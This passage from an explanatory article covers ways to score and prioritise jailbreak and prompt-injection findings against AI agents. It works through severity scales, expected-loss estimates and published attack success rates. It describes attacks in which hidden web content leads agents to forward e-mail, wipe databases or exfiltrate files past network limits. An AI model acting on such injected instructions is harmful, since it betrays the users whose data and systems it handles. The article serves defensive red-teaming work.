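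However, raising a level is discretionary, so two assessors could agree on all four scores and still give a rare but grave jailbreak different levels. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but object to companies grading their own weaknesses, and that objection applies especially to this step because it depends on judgment.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a similar scale in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four components, each scored from 0 to 3. The components closely follow Anthropic's axes. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the ratings before then.

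| Component | A score of 0 means | A score of 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | Attacks comparable to those from a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works across at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person has to steer it | A novice can run a largely automated attack |
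| Ease of discovery | Takes heavy spending on model use, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The components fall into two groups, severity and likelihood, which assessors combine into a rating from low to critical. Red teams could misread "likelihood", which in this framework means how easily attackers can find and use a jailbreak, not how often it works once they have it. A published jailbreak that works 1% of the time could therefore get a higher likelihood score than a secret one that always works.

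Kumari notes in *Explained* that a prompt that fails to get past a safeguard once may succeed when repeated. None of the four factors Kumari describes is a success rate, but frequency could still affect the score indirectly. A jailbreak that fails without constant human adjustment should score low on ease of deployment, whereas one that a program can retry automatically is no harder for a novice to use than a reliable one.

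Ease of discovery accounts for what an attacker spends to find a jailbreak, but not what they spend to use it. An attacker might spend thousands of dollars to find one that works every time, or find one for free that takes a thousand attempts per success. A rating based on discovery costs would treat these two jailbreaks very differently even if the total cost of one success were the same.

Tom's Hardware adds that developers should still deal with a jailbreak that scores 0, but through ordinary policies and security ratings.

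### AIVSS and unpredictable agents

The e-mail finding needs a severity scale for AI agents. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, has developed one called AIVSS. In version 0.8, an assessor starts with the CVSS 4.0 base score and adds points for properties of the agent that could make the flaw more harmful.

The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. These are autonomy, control of tools, use of natural language, awareness of context, non-determinism, opacity, memory between sessions, changes of identity, interaction with other agents, and the ability to modify itself. If $C$ is the CVSS score and $F$ is the sum of the ten factors, the added points are

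$$\text{uplift} = (10-C)\times\frac{F}{10}\times T$$

and the final score is

$$\text{AIVSS} = (C+\text{uplift})\times M$$

The threat multiplier $T$ is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor $M$ is 1 with weak or no protection, 0.83 with partial protection, and 0.67 with strong protection. As in CVSS, scores of 9.0 and above are critical, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 4.0 to 6.9 medium.

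OWASP defines non-determinism as variation in an agent's output or actions for identical inputs. An agent that follows fixed rules or uses a fixed seed gets 0, one with limited variation and strict guardrails gets 0.5, and one with high variation and weak guardrails gets 1. For a flaw with a working demonstration and no protection, moving from 0 to 1 raises the final score by 0.097 × (10 − C), where C is the flaw's CVSS score. The increase is about 0.6 points for a CVSS score of 4 and about 0.1 for a score of 9.

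An attack that works only sometimes because the agent is unpredictable therefore scores slightly higher than one that exploits the same flaw in a predictable agent. But the factor applies to the agent, not the individual attack, so an attack that works 1 time in 50 gets the same points for it as one that works 49 times in 50.

OWASP's worked examples sometimes apply the non-determinism factor to the attack as well. In one, a malicious software library takes over an agent's computer, and the agent gets the maximum for non-determinism partly because the hidden code may activate only some of the time. In another, an attacker uses a faked identity to extort a chief executive, and OWASP justifies the maximum by saying that the outcome depends on how the target responds. In both examples, the chance that the attack will fail counts toward a higher score, but the effect is small. Setting non-determinism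 to 0 would leave the library attack's score at 9.7 and lower the extortion attack's from 9.3 to 9.0, which is still critical.

A reasonable argument for adding these points is that an unpredictable agent is harder to test, so a red team is more likely to miss something serious. OWASP also recognises that a flaw may appear only under certain random conditions, and says assessors should therefore consider probability as well as whether an attack is possible. But the formula has no term for that probability, so the scale accounts for uncertainty about an agent's behaviour but omits the evidence a red team collects to reduce it.

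Failures could still lower a score through CVSS if the assessor treats them as a sign that the attack is complex or depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. That adjustment has only two settings, as the earlier comparison of CVSS versions showed for race conditions. An assessor who made it and also gave the maximum for non-determinism would use the same 46 failures to both lower and raise the score.

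### What the JEF score leaves out

0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for attacks on models from several companies, has its own scale. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* presents it as an equivalent of CVSS for ranking jailbreaks. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*, the score is

$$\text{JEF} = 10\times(0.25\,B_V+0.15\,B_M+0.30\,R+0.30\,D)$$

Here $B_V$ is the share of tested companies with an affected model, $B_M$ is the share of tested models affected, $R$ is the share of tested subjects on which the jailbreak works, and $D$ is the average quality of the output, from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 companies and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects, and has an average quality of 0.8. Its score is 6.95.

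0DIN also sets minimum quality scores of 70% or 80%, depending on the subject, for reports to its bounty programme. These scores measure how much forbidden content a response contains, not how often the attack succeeds. A response that scores 75% could be the only success in 100 attempts. Thal (2026) explains in *JEF Framework Expansion* that the quality scores contribute to the overall JEF score, which 0DIN uses for triage and disclosure.

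The formula has no term for the number of attempts, but that number can change the score a great deal. Suppose an attack works 8% of the time on each of ten models, two from each of five companies, and one success is enough to call a model affected. A tester who tries it once on each model will find 0.8 affected models on average, and the two terms for companies and models will contribute about 0.5 points. With 50 tries per model, nearly all ten will count as affected, and the same terms will contribute almost the full 4 points. The tester who makes more attempts would therefore report a much higher severity for the same attack.

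The quality term has a similar problem. If the average includes only successful outputs, a jailbreak that works once in 50 tries gets the same quality score as one that always works. If each refusal counted as zero, a success rate of 8% would lower the quality in 0DIN's example from 80% to 6.4% and the score from 6.95 to 4.74. A JEF score would be much easier to interpret if testers also reported the number of attempts per model and how they counted refusals in the average.

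0DIN requires a jailbreak to affect at least one model outside the Grok, Mistral and Command R families, because it considers those models too likely to break their own content rules.

### Scoring the e-mail finding

Most of these rules and scales deal with forbidden knowledge or offensive hacking skills, so they don't cover the e-mail finding, which involves neither.

| Rule or scale | Does it cover the e-mail finding? |
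|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Yes, if the agent is an OpenAI product. At 8% it fails the 50% rule and would need the exception for high impact. |
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | No. It pays for jailbreaks that answer biological questions. |
| Cyber Jailbreak Severity | No. Forwarding an e-mail gives an attacker no new hacking capability. |
| Frontier Model Forum's framework | No, for the same reason. |
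| AIVSS | Yes. |
| JEF | No. It has no quality test for an action such as sending an e-mail. |

Google's bounty program would be another option if the agent were Google's. According to the Effective Altruism Forum essay, Google pays for reports of sensitive e-mail leaks, among other failures, and offers up to $20,000 for the most serious flaws in its most important products. The essay's summary of Google's rules mentions no minimum success rate.

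To get an AIVSS score, the team first needs a CVSS score. Suppose that score is 7.0. The agent gets 1 for autonomy, because it sends e-mail without confirmation, and 1 each for language and non-determinism. It gets 0.5 each for tools, context and opacity, and 0 for the other four factors, so the sum is 4.5. With a working demonstration, the uplift is 3 × 0.45 × 0.97, or about 1.3. This brings the score to 8.3, which is high, before any allowance for protection.

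The team would get 8.3 from these inputs whether the attack had worked 4 times in 50 or 48 times. If the developer fixed the agent's seed, non-determinism would drop to 0 and the score to 8.0. If everything else were fixed too, the attack would either always or never work on a given page. An attack that always worked would therefore score 0.3 points lower than the one that works 8% of the time.

The team can make better use of its counts when setting the mitigation factor. The agent had an injection filter switched on during the test, and OWASP tells assessors to assume weak protection unless they can demonstrate otherwise. The team could run the attack another 50 times on a test copy with the filter off. If the attack then worked 30 times, the filter would clearly be stopping most attempts, and a factor of 0.83 for partial protection would lower the score to 6.9, or medium. If it worked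 5 times, the team would have no evidence that the filter helps, and the score should stay at 8.3.

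## Using frequency to decide what to fix first

A fix team can rank its findings by estimating how much damage each attack would do in a month if nobody fixed it. Ranking by AIVSS score instead would make little use of the team's success counts. Ranking by success frequency alone would ignore severity, so the team could fix a common but harmless failure before a rare but disastrous one.

1. Estimate the success probability $p$ from fresh runs, and keep its confidence interval.
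2. Count the exposures $N$, meaning the occasions in a month on which the agent will probably meet the attack.
3. Decide how many attempts $k$ an attacker gets at each exposure.
4. Estimate the loss $L$ from a success.
5. Multiply, then try the lowest and highest plausible values to see whether the order changes.

If the attempts are independent and a second success at the same exposure does no further damage, the calculation is

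$$\text{expected loss} = N \times \left[1-(1-p)^k\right] \times L$$

With one attempt per exposure, the expected loss is simply $N \times p \times L$.

### A queue of four findings

Suppose the team has four findings in its queue. A is the e-mail finding. The attack in B makes a support agent issue a small refund, the one in C makes a maintenance agent wipe a customer database, and the one in D sends a meeting invitation to a stranger. The exposures and losses are invented, and the losses are in arbitrary units.

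| Finding | Successes | Exposures a month | Loss per success | Expected loss a month | Range from the 95% interval for $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: e-mail | 4 of 50 (8%) | 1,000 | 100 | 8,000 | 2,200 to 19,200 |
| B: refund | 45 of 50 (90%) | 20 | 50 | 900 | 780 to 970 |
| C: database | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 5 | 1,000,000 | 25,000 | 600 to 138,000 |
| D: invitation | 25 of 50 (50%) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 360 to 650 |

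The order is B, D, A, C by success frequency and C, A, B, D by expected loss. Attack C, which almost never works, moves from last place to first when ranked by expected loss.

C's lead over A is uncertain, though. The exact interval for 1 success in 200 runs is about 0.01% to 2.8%, and if C's true success rate is under 0.16%, its expected loss is below A's 8,000. At a rate of 0.16%, 200 runs would still produce at least one success about 27% of the time, so the team can't rule out a rate that low.

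More runs on C are therefore worth paying for. At the e-mail finding's price of $0.12 per run, another 1,800 would cost $216. If they brought the total to 10 successes in 2,000, the range would narrow to between about 12,000 and 46,000, and C would very probably go first. If they produced no further successes, the estimate would drop to 2,500 and A would go first. More runs on B would waste money, because no plausible success rate would move it above A.

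Before paying for more runs, someone should read the transcript of C's one success. If the judge was wrong to count it as a success, the count becomes 0 in 200. C should still stay in the queue, because the 95% upper bound would be 1.5%, which allows an expected loss of up to about 74,000 a month.

The team also has to consider how long each fix takes. If a complete fix takes 2 days for A and 20 for C, each day of work on A prevents 4,000 units of loss a month, compared with 1,250 for C. It would make sense to finish A first, as long as the team can switch off or restrict C's agent in the meantime.

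### Retries and better attacks

The table assumes each attacker makes one attempt per exposure. With 20 independent attempts, the expected loss from C rises from 25,000 to about 477,000 and the loss from A from 8,000 to about 81,000. The loss from B rises only from 900 to 1,000, because retries add little to an attack that already works 90% of the time. A team that ignores retries will therefore underestimate the loss from attacks that rarely work much more than the loss from attacks that usually work.

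Publishing a finding can have a similar effect, because other people will try to improve the attack. In CAISI's tests, tailored injections succeeded much more often. If someone improved the e-mail attack to 80%, its expected loss would be 80,000 and it would rank above C. The measured frequency applies only to the attack that the red team tried, so before disclosure the team should also calculate the loss for a much higher $p$.

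### How rough the other numbers are

The confidence interval covers only the success probability, and the estimates of exposures and loss are usually less reliable. A red team can repeat an attack 50 times to see how often it succeeds, but it can't delete 50 real customer databases to measure the average loss. If C's loss were 100,000 instead of 1,000,000, its expected loss would be 2,500, which is below A's.

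Loss is hard to estimate partly because a successful attack may lead to other harm. CAISI highlights a test in which the hijacked agent downloads and runs a malicious script. The attack often worked, and the script could let the attacker launch many further attacks, so the loss estimate has to include those too.

Rough estimates are still enough to rank some findings. Suppose the team is 95% sure that each estimate of exposures and loss is within a factor of three of the truth, that A's success probability is about as uncertain, and that all these errors are independent. Then there is only about a 4% chance that B is worse than A. But there is about a 30% chance that D is worse than B, so the team might as well fix whichever of those two is easier.

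Many companies score likelihood and severity from 1 to 4 and multiply the scores instead of making numerical estimates. Suppose the likelihood score is 1 below 1%, 2 from 1% to 10%, 3 from 10% to 50%, and 4 from 50% up. The severity score is 1 for a loss up to 10, 2 up to 1,000, 3 up to 100,000, and 4 above that. B then gets 4 × 2 = 8, while A, C and D all get 4, even though the expected loss per exposure is 5,000 for C, 45 for B and 0.5 for D.

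Multiplying the scores is invalid because they are ordinal, meaning they show only order. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, and here it can be thousands of times as bad. The same objection applies to multiplying an AIVSS score of 8.3 by a success frequency of 8%. OWASP's AIVSS document includes a caveat about ordinal scales. A team with only rough guesses can write each one as a power of ten and add the exponents, which is the same as multiplying the guesses.

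### Decision trees

SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute introduced in 2019, does without multiplication. It is a decision tree. In the version that the US cybersecurity agency CISA publishes, an analyst answers four questions about a flaw:

- Are attackers already exploiting it, or is there a public demonstration?
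- Can an attacker automate the attack?
- Would a success give partial or total control of the affected software?
- How badly would it harm the organisation's essential work and the public?

The answers lead to one of four decisions, ranging from "Track" (fix on the normal schedule) to "Act" (fix as soon as possible).

The question about automation matters most for attacks that work only sometimes. In SSVC, the question is whether an attacker can "reliably" automate the steps up to and including exploitation. An attack that usually fails still qualifies if a script can retry it, though an analyst could read "reliably" as excluding it. The e-mail attack needs no human effort after the attacker publishes the page, so the answer should be yes whether it succeeds 8% or 80% of the time. If C required someone to study each company's database by hand, the answer for C would be no.

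When two analysts using a decision tree reach different decisions, they can see which question they answered differently, whereas two who estimate losses of 900 and 9,000 may have to go back over every input. The tree also doesn't require anyone to put a number on the loss of a database. But an attack that works 8% of the time and one that works 0.08% of the time can get the same four answers, even though the first would do 100 times as much damage over the same exposures. It is therefore sensible to use the tree to sort findings into a few levels of urgency, and expected loss to order the findings within each level.

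### Outcomes that demand a fix at any frequency

Some people would put C first without any calculation, because wiping a customer database is unacceptable however rarely it happens. CAISI takes a milder version of this view on its ransom test.

There is a good argument for it, because the expected loss of 25,000 a month is only an average. C has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in a year, and it costs nothing in a year when it doesn't succeed. A large company that faces many such risks can plan around the average, but a small company can't if one successful attack would bankrupt it. Loss estimates are also least reliable for events that have never happened.

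The rule is hard to apply in practice because no number of runs can show that an attack never works. If the team keeps training the model until the frequency is zero, it will never know when to stop. The rule is more useful when it limits what the agent is able to do. For example, an engineer can implement and check the rule "No agent may delete a database without a person's approval." The rule also has to cover only a few outcomes, because a team that declares half its queue unacceptable still has to decide which of those findings to fix first.

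### What a partial fix achieves

Most fixes make an attack succeed less often without stopping it entirely. Suppose the developer trains the model and the e-mail attack's success probability drops from 8% to 1%. The table shows how this affects a broadcast attacker, whose page reaches 1,000 agents a month, and a patient attacker, who has 300 free and independent tries at one victim.

| Success probability | Expected broadcast loss a month | Chance that 300 tries succeed at least once |
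|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8,000 | practically 100% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 26% |
| 0.017% | 17 | 5% |

The fix prevents seven eighths of the broadcast harm but barely protects the patient attacker's victim. To reduce that attacker's chance of ever succeeding to 5%, the developer would have to cut the success probability per attempt to about 1 in 5,850. Confirming a rate that low would take roughly 17,500 runs without a success.

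Real safeguards show both patterns. In Anthropic's earlier browser test, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the company's old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The improvement is close to the one in the example. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1% rate as still a meaningful risk.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, the safety report published with the model in May 2026, reports a case where safeguards helped only against single attempts. The model was operating a computer through its graphical interface in 14 test scenarios. Safeguards lowered the success rate of single attempts from 7.1% to 5.1%, but an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in 7 of the 14 scenarios without safeguards and in 8 with them. The extra scenario had only one success in 200 attempts, so the safeguards probably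 did no harm.

Training on more attacks doesn't necessarily help either. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH. They used two automated tools to attack a small model, Qwen3-4B, and retrained one copy on each tool's successful attacks. One tool found 7,132 attacks and the other 4,282. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse against new attacks. At its worst, it was hijacked on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy.

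That gap alone could be luck, since two equally good models would differ by that much about one time in ten. But the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups, and the researchers offer a plausible explanation. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it with new wording, so thousands of successes may come from only a few techniques. A triage queue can have the same problem, so a team should merge reports of the same technique before ranking them.

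The researchers then built PIPETTE, a system that rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks succeeded on average less than 0.5% of the time against the resulting agents. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen as known weak spots. So training that looks nearly perfect against standard attacks can still leave agents noticeably vulnerable to a persistent attacker, though much less vulnerable than the simple formula might suggest.

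### Training the model or removing the permission

A developer can also stop the e-mail attack by removing the agent's permission to send e-mail to outside addresses, though users then lose that feature. If software outside the model enforces this restriction, the attack fails no matter how often the model follows the hidden text.

The developer can compare that cost with the loss that would remain after training. Suppose users value outside forwarding at 5,000 units a month. If the only threat is the broadcast page, training leaves an expected loss of 1,000, and the developer should keep the feature. But if ten attackers a month each make 300 tries against a different customer, whose mailbox is worth 10,000, training would only cut the expected damage from 100,000 to about 95,000. The developer should then remove the permission, unless monitoring would catch the attackers long before their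 300th try.

Training can also make an agent less useful, and the effect differs greatly between methods. Help Net Security reports that PIPETTE's version of Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original's 62%. PromptGuard, a detector that discards any document it flags, blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE under one attack, but the agent using it finished only 16% of its users' tasks. Removing one rarely used permission could easily reduce usefulness less than a detector like that does.

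The developer could limit the permission rather than remove it, letting the agent e-mail the user's existing contacts but requiring confirmation before it writes to anyone else. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes both kinds of limit. Because no detector catches every injection, fixed rules outside the model restrict which links Gemini can open or send information to. A separate agent is also supposed to require the user's confirmation before high-impact actions. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft's FIDES relies on information flow control, in which software tracks where data came from and blocks certain actions on that basis.

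These limits can fail too. VentureBeat describes an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The agent's software blocked most outgoing connections but allowed those to Anthropic's servers, and the attack used that route to steal files. Confirmation depends on users noticing that something is wrong, and Willison, whom VentureBeat quotes, thinks it is unfair to expect ordinary users to watch for signs of prompt injection. Developers should therefore test permission limits as carefully as trained models, though a gap in a fixed rule is usually easier to close once someone finds it.

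### Reading a developer's published rates

A company that builds on someone else's model may need a first estimate of $p$ before it has run its own tests. Anthropic publishes attack success rates for each surface, or kind of environment in which an agent works. All the rates below are for models using extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it acts. "Repeated" is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded, or at least one of 10 for the browser.

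| Model and surface | Single attempt, no safeguards | Repeated, no safeguards | Single attempt, safeguards | Repeated, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% | 9.7% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.0% | 57.5% | 2.1% | 37.5% |
| Opus 4.8, graphical interface | 7.1% | 50.0% | 5.1% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 62.8% | 0.5% | 3.9% |

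Opus 4.6's attack success rate was 0% on one surface and 78.6% for a persistent attacker on the graphical interface, but this gap reflects the attacker as well as the surface. VentureBeat presents the results as the same attack moved from one surface to another. But Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 says that the test on the graphical interface used a stronger version of the automated attacker, because the old version no longer succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking. Against the old version, Opus 4.6 also scored 0% on the graphical interface.

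The 0% in coding didn't last as a benchmark result either. For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic and Gray Swan trained a stronger coding attacker, which succeeded within 200 attempts in 57.5% of scenarios against Opus 4.8 and 60% against Opus 4.7. Anthropic warns readers not to compare these results with those in earlier cards, and gives no rate for Opus 4.6 under the new attacker. A deployer who entered $p = 0$ for a coding agent in February would have had good reason to revise it in May.

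The browser rates for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 also aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic changed the test between them. Opus 4.6 had a single-attempt rate of 0.29% without safeguards in its own card, while Opus 4.8 had a rate of 31.5%, more than 100 times higher. The newer test used 129 harder environments and attacks by professional red-teamers, and the older Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 50.7% on it.

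Safeguards matter more for the browser than for any other surface in the table. They cut Opus 4.8's single-attempt rate from 31.5% to 0.5%, and the number of scenarios with any success from 81 to 5. On the graphical interface, they cut Opus 4.6's repeated-attempt rate from 78.6% to 57.1%. If that test used 14 scenarios, the number given in later cards, the drop is from 11 scenarios to 8, which could easily be chance.

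A deployer has to find out which of these rates applies to its own product. According to VentureBeat, the 0.5% rate is for Anthropic's own browser products, and developers who use the model through the API don't get those safeguards. Suppose such a developer expects 1,000 exposures a month and a loss of 100 per success, as in finding A. At 31.5%, the expected monthly loss is 31,500, which would put the attack at the top of the queue, above C. At 0.5%, it is 500, the same as for the unwanted meeting invitations.

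Even the correct rate needs adjusting, sometimes up and sometimes down. Anthropic's red-teamers developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7 and then reused them on Opus 4.8, so attacks written for Opus 4.8 could succeed more often. But in the automated tests, the attacker could practise on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 points out that real attackers usually have neither advantage.

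Rates from different companies are even harder to combine. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, down from 0.998 for an earlier model. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, the success rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. VentureBeat rightly objects to comparing that rate with Anthropic's 31.5%, because the surfaces and attackers were different. It advises buyers to treat a surface with no published rate as untested.

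An average can also hide a single weak spot. Attacks on Opus 5, the successor to Opus 4.8, succeeded 0.54% of the time on the graphical interface, and Anthropic reports that every success came from one of the 14 scenarios. The rate was therefore about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the others. Opus 5.5, which followed in September 2026, did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test that Anthropic reports, but that doesn't show whether the weakness in that scenario is gone. A deployer whose product resembles that scenario should use 7.5% in its calculation until it has run the attack on its own system, with its own prompts and permissions.
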